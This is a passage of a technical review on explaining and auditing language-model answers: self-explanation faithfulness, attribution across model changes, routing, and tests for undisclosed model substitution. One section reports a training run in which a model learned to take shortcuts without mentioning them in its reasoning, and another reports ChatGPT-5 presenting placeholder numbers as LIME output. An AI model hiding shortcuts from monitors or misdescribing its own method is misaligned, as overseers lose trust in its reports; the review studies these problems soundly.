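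Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of profiles, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The subjects included heart disease, income, employees who might leave, and moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups. Every model's gain, averaged over five predictors, was positive, ranging from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The most capable models didn't give the most informative explanations. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34%.

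The gain varied widely by subject. It was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse, with a gain of −30%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, with the explanation that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, even though that principle implied continuing straight again.

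Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened for about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. The label is somewhat too strong, because it doesn't require that any predictor would have guessed right without the explanation. Some of these cases may be hard to predict with any explanation, and some may come from chance in the first model's answers. But chance can't account for most of the unpredictability. By sampling Qwen3-32B's answers repeatedly, the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor could reach a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured.

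The gain also depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors improved by 11 to 12 percentage points, and the two stronger ones by about 5. Without an explanation, the predictors too often predicted that the new profile would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Any sensible explanation might therefore help by making the predictor more likely to predict the same answer, even if it contained no information about the first model's reasons.

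### Explanations written by a second model

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family:

| Model that gave the answer | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
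| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were more useful in every family, even when the other explanations came from stronger models. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both expected a particular employee to leave the company. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Claude pointed to a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. For a similar employee with more education and more years at the company, all five predictors guessed GPT-5.2's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

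But the advantage is small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and explanations from other models still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Any capable model that had considered the same question and reached the same answer could therefore have supplied most of what helped the predictors.

The remaining advantage may be due to what Mayne and colleagues call privileged self-knowledge, information about the model that an observer of its inputs and outputs doesn't have. Rereading hidden reasoning can't be the only source, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce any and still had a small advantage. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. The results in the table are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but they could arise without the model observing its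 own computation. If training has led a model to weight age heavily in heart disease, it will probably do so both when making a diagnosis and when explaining one. Its explanation would then describe its general tendencies fairly well without reporting how it reached this particular answer.

An explanation of the model's tendencies might help an engineer predict how the assistant will handle other contracts with amendments. But a compliance officer who wants to know whether the email affected one answer needs a report on that answer, and the predictive test doesn't show that self-explanations provide one.

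Some layers use a second model to explain the first model's answers, which lets the company keep the explaining model when it replaces the one that answers. For the contract, the second model might write that the first term ends in December 2027 and that the amendment adds a year. This is a useful argument for the date because the manager can check it against A and B. But the second model would write the same thing if the first had copied the email, or if the company had switched to a new model that reached the same date in another way. A layer should therefore present such text as reasons to accept the answer, not as an explanation of why the model gave it.

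The study may also overstate how well this works in practice. Mayne and colleagues used substitute explanations only from models that had reached the same answer by themselves. A model that has to explain an answer it wouldn't have given may well write something less informative.

### Removing the evidence that a model names

Other researchers tested self-explanations by changing the parts of the input that the model named, and reached a more negative conclusion. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B decide whether two records, such as two product listings, describe the same thing, using ten datasets. Along with each answer, the model had to score how much each field had contributed and write an altered pair of records that would reverse the answer.

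The numbers depended on the prompt. The researchers used a plain prompt, one that required step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. They compared the resulting rankings of the fields with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. At 0.5, two rankings put a quarter of the pairs of fields in opposite orders. This is worrying for anyone who wants to display the numbers, but it doesn't prove that they were wrong. Requiring step-by-step reasoning may change how the model decides, so each explanation could be right about its own run.

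Teofili and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the fields with the highest scores, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and sending the records again. If the scores were good, accuracy should fall sharply after the first few deletions. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of fields deleted, so lower values are better. At the level of whole fields, the area was between 0.15 and 0.32 for self-explanations and below 0.1 for LEMON and CERTA, two methods that compute scores by changing the records many times and observing the answers. The altered records that the models wrote reversed the answer 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for methods that search for such changes by trial and error.

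The comparison favours the experimental methods, LEMON and CERTA, because they score fields by altering them and the test checks those scores by deleting fields. CERTA's perfect record on reversed answers is also expected, because it keeps copying in values from another record until the answer changes. But unlike the models' own scores, these methods give engineers a change they can rely on, because it has already reversed the answer in a trial.

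Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had produced their numbers, and collected 20 replies from each. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME, the method that fits a straight line to many trials, and gave the formulas. A single reply can't include the repeated trials that LIME requires, and in several cases ChatGPT-5 described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb based on which fields differed and stated that it hadn't run the full algorithm. Llama's descriptions changed from record to record. A layer that displayed ChatGPT-5's account would have made invented numbers look rigorous.

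With two of the prompts, Claude's scores seemed much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when readers most need a good explanation, but this result may come from the way faithfulness was measured. The main test measures accuracy against the correct answers. If the researchers used the same measure here, deleting the fields behind a wrong answer could make the answer right, which would raise the accuracy and make a good explanation look poor.

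In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on transcripts of school mathematics lessons. Nine open language models rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7 and, in response to a separate prompt, listed the ten most influential sentences. The researchers deleted these sentences one by one and had the model rate the transcript again. For the largest Qwen 3 model, the ten deletions lowered the rating by about 0.39 points in total, while deleting random sentences had almost no effect. For Mistral Small, the total was only 0.03 points.

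Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, gives more faithful explanations than language models do. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They computed SHAP for small models they had trained for the task, not for the language models, so the two methods explained different models. The totals for SHAP ranged from 0.05 to 0.33 points, well within the range for the language models' own lists. The measure also adds rises and falls in the rating together. Deleting an example of poor feedback should raise the rating, so a list that correctly named both good and poor feedback could total near zero.

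Herrewijnen and colleagues object to deletion tests of language models in general because the models may answer from memory after the evidence is deleted, vary from run to run, or react to a small change in punctuation. Deleting words can also leave text so unnatural that the model behaves differently. Repeated trials and random deletions can measure some of these problems, as Bueno and colleagues' comparison shows. Answers from memory are harder to avoid, as Abbas and colleagues' results for ContextCite suggest.

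### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Suppose the assistant says it took the contract's end date from the email. If the model's answer follows the date in the email when that date is changed, a reader who trusted the explanation would predict the new answer correctly. But deleting the email wouldn't change the answer, because A and B are enough to produce it. The explanation is therefore useful by Mayne and colleagues' measure, at least for changes of this kind, but unfaithful by a measure based on deletion.

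The studies also used different baselines. Mayne and colleagues compared self-explanations with no explanation, while Teofili and colleagues compared them with methods that run many experiments. Self-explanations may well be more useful than no explanation but worse than those methods. Even in the more positive study, about two-thirds of the predictors' mistakes remained.

The form of the explanation probably also matters. Mayne and colleagues let the models explain themselves in prose, and a statement like "the short time at the company matters most" is enough to help a predictor. Teofili and colleagues required an exact number for every field, and ChatGPT-5's references to placeholders suggest that models fill in such numbers without much basis. Neither team applied its measure to the other's explanations, so it isn't clear how much each difference between the studies contributes to their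 disagreement. Both studies used short questions with two possible answers, and Mayne and colleagues describe extending the work to free text as an open problem.

The most promising way for a layer to use a self-explanation is to decide which experiment to run. Teofili and colleagues' method, ELLMER, does this by collecting the fields that the model names most often under the three prompts and running trials on those fields only. The results were nearly as good as those of the full experimental methods, with up to ten times fewer tokens according to the paper's summary, or ten to a hundred times fewer according to its results section.

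In the contract example, the assistant claims to have used the email, so the layer would test the email first, with one request that changes its date and another that deletes it. The layer could then report both results to the engineer instead of the claim. It should also test other documents, because a model may have relied on a document that its explanation leaves out.

### How training affects what a model writes

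Many models write out reasoning before they answer. Mayne and colleagues compared this reasoning with explanations written for the user in the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning is available, and found that the explanations helped the predictors more. The reasoning was on average more than five times as long, so the relevant parts may have been harder to find.

Older studies, mostly from 2023 to 2025, tested written reasoning by hiding a cue in the prompt that pushed the model towards a certain answer, then checking whether the model mentioned the cue. It often didn't. Mayne and colleagues note that newer models follow such cues less often, so these tests have less to measure.

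More recent evidence from Google suggests that training can make written reasoning less revealing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the model's improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

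This was one training run, but a model penalized for admitting a shortcut can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. A company that rents a model would have little chance of noticing if an update made the model's reasoning less open, because the explanations on the manager's screen might look just as good as before.

A similar problem could affect Khan and Bhuyan's proposal for better citations. They suggest planting words during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows them. This would reward a model that cites the passages it used, but it would equally reward one that answers from memory and picks its citations by meaning. The developer would need a test that the penalty doesn't cover, such as changing the fact in the cited passage, to find out which kind of model the training had produced.

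## What changes when the model is replaced

Replacing the model can stop an explanation layer from working, or leave it running with wrong explanations. The first failure is usually easy to notice. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models and found that the format of the replies varied between models. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped some of its output in extra metadata. A quotation check that expects each quotation in a fixed place would then find nothing and reject every claim, which users would soon notice. The second failure causes no error. The layer may still tell the manager that the contract's end date depends on the email when this was true only of the old model, and the screen will look the same as before.

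### Which parts carry over

| Part of the layer | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| Log and hashes | Keep, but check how the new provider alters requests |
| Search for exact quotations | Keep |
| Database provenance | Keep |
| Entailment checker | Keep the software and measure its error rate again |
| Threshold for showing claims | Calibrate again |
| Attribution scores and reproducing passages | Compute again for each answer |
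| The model's own citations and reasons | Collect with each answer and test their faithfulness again |

The parts of an explanation layer that carry over to a new model are those that use only texts and records. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a source supports a claim from evidence that the source caused it. Evidence of causation applies only to one particular model.

The same is true of reproducing passages, which Lin and colleagues define in terms of one model's answers. The layer can keep its judge of equivalence, though, because the judge can be a different model from the one that gives the answers.

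Self-explanations also need new tests because their consistency varies between models. Teofili and colleagues compared the fields that each model scored as important with the fields it changed when it had to reverse its answer. The two agreed poorly for ChatGPT-5, even less for Llama 3.1, and better for Claude. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that eleven leading models rarely gave a faithful account of what had influenced their answers, either omitting information that mattered or citing information that didn't. Training a model to report one kind of influence could also make it worse at reporting another. When one model was trained only on suggestions from users, its score for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. A team should therefore test separately how faithfully a model reports the influence of documents, tool outputs and the operator's instructions.

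An attribution score for an answer from June describes the model that ran in June, and computing the score requires running trials on that model. The explanation layer can no longer do this once the provider shuts the model down. A company that may have to explain old decisions should run the trials and store the results while the model is still available.

### Agreement on answers and on reasons

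Two models that give the same answers may still depend on different parts of the context. Chlenski and colleagues measured this in their BoolQ experiment, in which eleven models from four families answered 3,270 questions with "true" or "false". For each prompt *x*, they computed the log-odds

ℓ(*x*) = log P("true") − log P("false"),

which are positive if the model leans towards "true". Δℓ is the change in the log-odds after the deletion of one part of the prompt, usually a sentence. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation, r², between two models' values of ℓ. *Attribution fidelity* is r² between their values of Δℓ. An r² of 1 means that a straight line converts one model's values exactly into the other's. Over all 55 pairs of models, the median was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions.

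Random variation explains very little of the lower figure. From five repeat runs, Chlenski and colleagues estimated that noise alone would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair. To estimate how much two models would agree without responding to what a sentence says, they shuffled one model's values of Δℓ among parts with the same role and position in prompts where the right answer and both models' answers were the same. This gave an r² of 0.175. The models therefore agree on which parts matter, but only moderately.

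The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is harder to interpret. Suppose two models both have log-odds of about +5 when the right answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false". Each value also varies randomly and independently of the other model's, with a standard deviation of 2. If half the right answers are "true", r² is 0.74, even though the models' log-odds are unrelated among questions with the same right answer. r² is high because both models usually favor the right answer. Attributions don't get this boost, because subtracting two log-odds for the same question cancels the +5 or −5.

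Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the right answer held fixed:

| Questions compared | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap shrinks or disappears in the second and third rows and reverses in the last two. In the last two rows, both models give the same answer to every question, so prediction fidelity measures only whether they are confident about the same questions. Keeping answers on one side also narrows the range of values, which tends to lower a correlation. The reversal therefore doesn't show that models agree more about reasons than about answers. Attribution fidelity varies less, staying between 0.43 and 0.56,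 so one model's attributions leave roughly half of the variation in another's unexplained, even where both models are right.

Agreement was much lower when the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, with median attribution fidelity falling to 0.168. Reusing highlights of individual words after a change of model is therefore even less justified.

Models can also react differently to new instructions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 on a harder benchmark, but when Chlenski and colleagues replaced the system prompt, the resulting changes in the two models' log-odds were almost unrelated (r² below 0.1). Prompts tuned for one model lowered another model's accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points compared with the plain prompt.

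### Why attention agreed but predicted little

Attention weights were far more similar across the open models than attributions were, yet they predicted almost nothing about the effect of removing a sentence. The reason becomes clearer if one splits that effect into its parts. Removing a sentence changes the model's internal state *z* by Δ*z*. If *v* is the direction that separates "true" from "false", then

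Δℓ = ‖Δ*z*‖ · ‖*v*‖ · cos(Δ*z*, *v*).

The first factor is the size of the change, and the cosine measures how well the change lines up with the answer. A large change at right angles to *v* has no effect on the answer. Between open models, the median r² was 0.843 for size but only 0.201 for alignment. The agreement on size is partly an artefact, because removing the system prompt moves every model's state a lot. For passage sentences alone, the median r² for size was 0.599.

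Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a sentence pushes the model towards "true" or "false". They do carry some information about how much a sentence matters. When direction was ignored, the two simpler ways of combining attention weights accounted for 12% to 14% of the size of passage sentences' effects. In the contract case, two models could attend equally to the email, one to copy its date and the other to compare that date with its own calculation.

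### Using an open model to explain a closed one

These results matter for companies that rent a closed model and study an open one in its place. The average figures aren't encouraging, but the open model does much better on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether Qwen 2.5-14B could identify the sentence in a passage that had the largest effect on GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. Qwen picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence for 82% of the questions in the top third and 47% of the rest. In the top third, a random choice would be right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time.

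Qwen's confidence could not replace this ranking, because across six closed or hosted models, Qwen found the right sentence slightly less often on the questions where it was most confident. A model can be confident in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence.

The method also fails when the closed model makes a mistake that the open one doesn't. Among the top third of questions, Qwen found the other model's most influential sentence 66% to 80% of the time when both gave the same wrong answer, but only 40% to 49% of the time when Qwen was right and the other model was wrong. A layer should at least withhold the open model's explanation when the two answers differ. Even if the answers agreed, the method would be poorly suited to the contract question, because removing any single source may leave the date unchanged.

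Bueno and colleagues offer some evidence that explanations transfer between models. They used SHAP to find the sentences in lesson transcripts that most influenced the ratings of small, specially trained models, then deleted those sentences from transcripts rated by large language models. Deleting the top sentence alone was often enough to shift the large models' ratings. Deleting sentences chosen by the large models had much less effect on the small ones. But the small models were hardly better at rating lessons than a constant guess, with an average error between 0.96 and 1.00 points, compared with 0.96 for the guess. The experiment shows that different models can react to the same sentence, but it provides little evidence on whether one good model can be used to explain another.

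Checking whether the new model agrees with the old model's reasoning is also not a useful test. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) reports that one model's written reasoning led others to the same answer more often, including the same wrong answer. Agreement may therefore only mean that the text was persuasive.

Like a self-explanation, an open model is most useful for suggesting which sentence to test first on the closed model.

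### Models of different sizes in one family

Companies often replace a large model with a smaller one from the same family to save money. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) call two models trust-equivalent if they base their predictions on the same parts of the input and a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in both. They tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

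For each input, the study used LIME and SHAP to find the three most influential words for each model. It then computed the Jaccard overlap between pairs of lists, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of three words have an overlap of 0.2 if they share one word and 0.5 if they share two.

| Models compared | Inference, LIME | Inference, SHAP | Paraphrase, LIME | Paraphrase, SHAP |
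|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B and 13B | 0.205 | 0.574 | 0.185 | 0.388 |
| 70B and 7B | 0.193 | 0.344 | 0.177 | 0.261 |
| 13B and 7B | 0.180 | 0.358 | 0.172 | 0.317 |

Rai and colleagues conclude that the models rely on different words. The LIME figures can't establish this, because LIME picks its trials at random and may list different words for the same model on a second run. An overlap of 0.2 between models would indicate a large difference if two runs on one model overlapped by 0.9, but almost no difference if they overlapped by only 0.25.

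The paper doesn't report this self-overlap. Rai and colleagues ran the comparison three times and found almost no variance, but that apparently refers to the average score over the whole test set, which can be very stable even if the individual lists change every time. The LIME figures barely differ between pairs of models, while the SHAP figures range from 0.26 to 0.57. We would expect this pattern if noise dominated LIME, but it isn't proof. LIME also gave overlaps of 0.44 to 0.56 between models in the older BERT family, so noise can't dominate it everywhere.

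Other studies show that the concern is reasonable. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, kept the model and the text fixed and changed only the number of trials LIME used. On three collections of text, the new explanations were on average 71.5% to 84% similar to the originals, with the lowest figure for the longest texts. These figures can't be compared directly with the Llama-2 ones because they use a different similarity measure. *S-LIME* (2021) shows how to get the missing number by repeating LIME 20 times on the same case and averaging the Jaccard overlap over all pairs of runs. In its example, on a table of measurements, the first three features were stable and the fourth and fifth were not.

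The evidence on confidence is clearer. On the inference task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 percentage points for the 70B model and about 1 point for the 7B model. On paraphrases, the 70B model had the smaller gap, 0.5 points compared with 1.4. When prompted to state their confidence, the two smaller models gave about 99% on average but were right only 85% to 89% of the time. After a switch to either of them, a rule that sends answers below 90% confidence to a person would flag almost no answers.

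Rai and colleagues trained each model separately for each task and compressed its weights to 4 bits, so some of the differences may come from the training or compression. The models also differed in accuracy, with the 7B model scoring 85.5% on the inference task and the 70B model 91.1%.

### A replacement test for the contract

For its own questions, a company can test directly whether two models depend on the same sources. Suppose the old and new models both answer that the contract ends on 31 December 2028. The team sends each of them the original context and three edited versions:

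| Context | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Original A, B and C | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Email C removed | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
| Email changed to 30 November 2028 | 30 November 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Amendment B changed to add two years | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2029 |

The old model relies on the email and leaves out the amendment when the email is missing, while the new model adds the amounts in the contract and the amendment. Neither an accuracy test on the original documents nor a check for support would show a difference between them.

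Removing the email doesn't always separate the models. If the old model could also do the sum without the email, both would answer 31 December 2028 in the second row. The false date in the third row would still distinguish them. The last row is needed because a model that ignores the email doesn't necessarily use the amendment.

Because of this difference, the team has to correct the contract records when it uses the new model, whereas correcting a wrong date in the email was enough to change the old model's answer. An unsigned amendment also becomes more dangerous with the new model.

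Since answers vary, the team should send each version several times. Even if ten tries all give the same answer, the model could still answer differently up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. With ten tries per version, the test takes 80 requests. With a context of 20,000 tokens per request, the input would cost about $3.20 if both models are priced like GPT-6.1 Sol. This is affordable for a sample of important questions, but probably not for every answer.

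To summarise many such tests, a team could adapt a statistic from *RADE* (2026), the share of requests on which two versions of a system choose different outcomes:

*D* = P[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)].

In its original form, *g* is only the type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a human. Both models answer the contract question, so *D* would be 0, a limitation *RADE* acknowledges. If *g* is the date instead, *D* is still 0 on the original context but 1 on the three edited ones. The team should therefore compute *D* separately for original and edited contexts.

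### What to rerun before a switch

A new model can score higher on average and still get questions wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) call these cases negative flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They studied five updates of small open models, in which average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, the old versions had each solved 121 to 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

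These flips are hard to predict. On one multiple-choice benchmark, a risk ranking based on the new model's confidence placed a flip above a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time, but only among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. When that was not known, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the one clear success they describe, accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or about three of 164 problems. A company that did this would have to keep explaining both models.

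A fixed set of questions with known answers is therefore hard to do without. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the provider, the model version, the prompt template, the ranking of search results or a large part of the document collection changes. Chishti and colleagues add that teams should group the tests by risk and set a minimum score for each group, so that a good average can't hide a failure in billing or security. They chose their own thresholds by intuition. Some prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so a single failure shouldn't be enough to reject a change.

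For an explanation layer, a sensible order is to start with the tests that need the least human work:

1. Send sample requests and confirm that the log, the answer format and any log-probabilities still work.
2. Compare the old and new answers question by question, and read those that changed.
3. Label the claims in a sample of new answers, measure the checker's errors on them and recalibrate the filter.
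4. Run the replacement test on questions where the company knows which sources should matter.
5. Change facts in cited documents and see whether the new model's citations and reasons change accordingly.

The fourth and fifth tests are also worth repeating on a schedule, because a provider may change a model without changing its name. In Chlenski and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier.

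### When software picks the model for each request

Some services switch models many times a day, using a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry among the commercial uses of routing. Many routers estimate which model will answer well. Some also consider queue length and recent delays, so if the manager asks the same question in the morning and the afternoon, different models could answer it.

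Routing can spoil an experiment that removes sources. Suppose the full context goes to a large model, which answers 31 December 2028. The layer then removes the email and sends the shorter request through the same router, which picks a small model that misses the amendment and answers 31 December 2027. The layer would attribute the different answer to the email when the change of model caused it. To avoid this, the layer should record which model the provider names for each answer and send every trial directly to that model. If the service doesn't allow that, the scores describe the whole routed service and should be labeled that way.

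Follow-up questions have the same problem because many routers treat each message separately. If the manager asks why the contract ends in 2028, a different model may explain the first model's answer.

Before turning on routing, the team has to run its tests on every model the router can choose. It also has to monitor how often the router chooses each one. Suppose 95% of one model's answers have full support and 80% of another's do. If the first handles four-fifths of the requests, the overall rate is 92%. If heavy traffic cuts its share to two-fifths, the overall rate falls to 86%, although neither model has changed. A separate threshold for each model prevents this, provided the layer can identify which model produced the answer.

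## Verifying which model answered

These test results apply only while the tested model is the one answering. The layer logs the model name that the provider's software returns with each answer, so the log records only what the provider reported. A signature protects the entry from later changes but doesn't show that the name was correct. If another model had worked out the contract's end date, the log could still show GPT-6.1 Sol.

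An undisclosed change need not be dishonest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider under heavy load may send requests to a less busy variant of the model. It may also save money by using a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Whatever the provider's motive, if a different model answers, the calibrated filter may miss its target, and the replacement test may no longer predict which correction would change the answer.

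### Evidence from resellers

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured ten commercial gateways, which resell access to many vendors' models through one interface, and found that some silently substituted one model for another (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*).

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers that don't disclose where their answers come from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 endpoints (one model offered by one service) at three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers to selected questions with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The team cautions that a fingerprint matching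 another model supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that poor accuracy may have other causes, such as an unstable service.

Both studies used the vendors' own APIs as the standard of comparison, so they provide no evidence about requests sent directly to a vendor. Some APIs return a system fingerprint, a code that typically changes when the provider replaces the model. The fingerprint is easy to log, but the provider supplies both it and the model name, so it is not an independent check.

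### Auditing as a statistical test

An auditor can instead compare the returned text with what the named model would have written. Cai and colleagues set this up as a hypothesis test. Let P(*y* | *x*) be the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The hypothesis that the provider is honest is

P_served(*y* | *x*) = P_named(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x*.

The auditor rejects the provider's claim that the named model answered if the returned answers would be too unlikely under that model. The test can wrongly flag an honest provider (a false alarm) or miss a substitution. Its power is the probability that it detects a substitution when there is one.

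Requiring identical text doesn't work, for the same reasons that a rerun may not match the log. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the models, always choosing the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly. The auditor therefore has to compare distributions. One method counts the positions at which two texts have the same token. If *k* is that count, the distance between the two sources of text is

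*D*² = average *k* between two API texts + average *k* between two reference texts − 2 × average *k* between one of each.

The distance is zero when both sources have the same distribution. To test whether an observed distance could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the texts between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

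Cai and colleagues found that small changes to a model are hard to detect from its text alone. On the smaller models, the distance test usually detected quantized versions only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider. Trained text classifiers were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores barely changed. On one set of exam questions, the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Asking a model to identify itself usually produced the name of its family and developer, but not its size or precision. Log-probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but to use them the auditor needs a copy of the model and a provider that returns them.

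Honest providers can also fail such a test. Cai and colleagues note that the distance can be large even for a reputable service, because serving software differs. A provider may also apply its own temperature, a penalty on repeated words or a default system prompt without documenting it.

### Allowing for legitimate settings

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tolerates these differences. It assumes that a setting such as temperature shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute model that handles only some of the requests makes individual answers look odd.

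The auditor runs a copy of the named model and feeds it each returned answer. At every token *t*, the copy gives the surprisal *s*ₜ, which is minus the log-probability of that token. It also gives the average surprisal *H*ₜ that the model's own choices would have at that point, and their variance σₜ². The score of an answer is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

A high *z* means that the answer is less probable under the model than the model's own text would be. Because *z* depends on the temperature, the auditor picks the temperature that brings the sum of all the *z* scores closest to zero. This offsets most of any shift that affects the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3.

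If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, about one in 740 answers from an honest model would score above 3. Real settings produce more outliers than that, so the auditor generates text locally under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and simulates many honest audits for each. The auditor then finds the 95th percentile of the number of outliers for each setting and uses the highest as the threshold, which came out between 5 and 8 answers in 200. If a substitute model writes a tenth of the answers, about 20 of the 200 come from it. With a threshold of 5, at least six answers in the batch must score above 3 for the audit to flag it.

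Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses from 26 ordinary endpoints, each serving one of two open models (Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it), and from seven endpoints serving possible substitutes. The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every ordinary endpoint. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers substituted, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, named model and answer length. The three exceptions all involved the previous release of the named model. In one of them, the test almost never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests.

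A company that repeats the audit has to allow for the growing chance of at least one false alarm. On the endpoint with the 6.9% false-alarm rate, twelve independent monthly audits would have a 58% chance of producing one or more. However, the rate was below 1% for 23 of the 26 endpoints.

The researchers classed the 26 endpoints as honest based on their documentation and a short test of whether they obeyed the requested temperature, but nobody could confirm that they were. The researchers also created the partial substitutions themselves, by mixing the substitutes' real answers with answers from their own copy of the named model, so the test may catch a real provider more or less often. An alarm doesn't always mean substitution. One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When the researchers left penalties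 out of the list of legitimate settings, the model developer's own endpoint failed 27% of the time in one series.

Another audit also had trouble telling changed settings from substituted models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its audit flagged 78% of substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, and presents this as evidence that the audit picks out substitutions. But the audit also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model ran with a different level of reasoning effort. Its estimate of the substituted share distinguished the two better, averaging 0.53 for substitutions and 0.14 for changes in effort. Auditors should therefore check the estimate as well as the flag.

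An API-TAIL audit uses 200 requests, costs less than 16 cents in API charges, and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. It also requires the weights of the model the provider claims to serve, so outsiders can't use it to audit closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. For those, the auditor can use a trusted endpoint as the reference, as *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does in a benchmark of 16 models from ten families. A match shows that the reseller's endpoint behaves like the vendor's, but the auditor still has to trust the vendor about which model it is running.

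### Marking the reasoning summaries

A provider that cooperates can make the audit much easier. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the short reasoning summaries that some services display beside an answer. In their system, SUMMARK, a trusted auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The auditor later counts the marked words in a summary and compares the count with what the named model normally produces.

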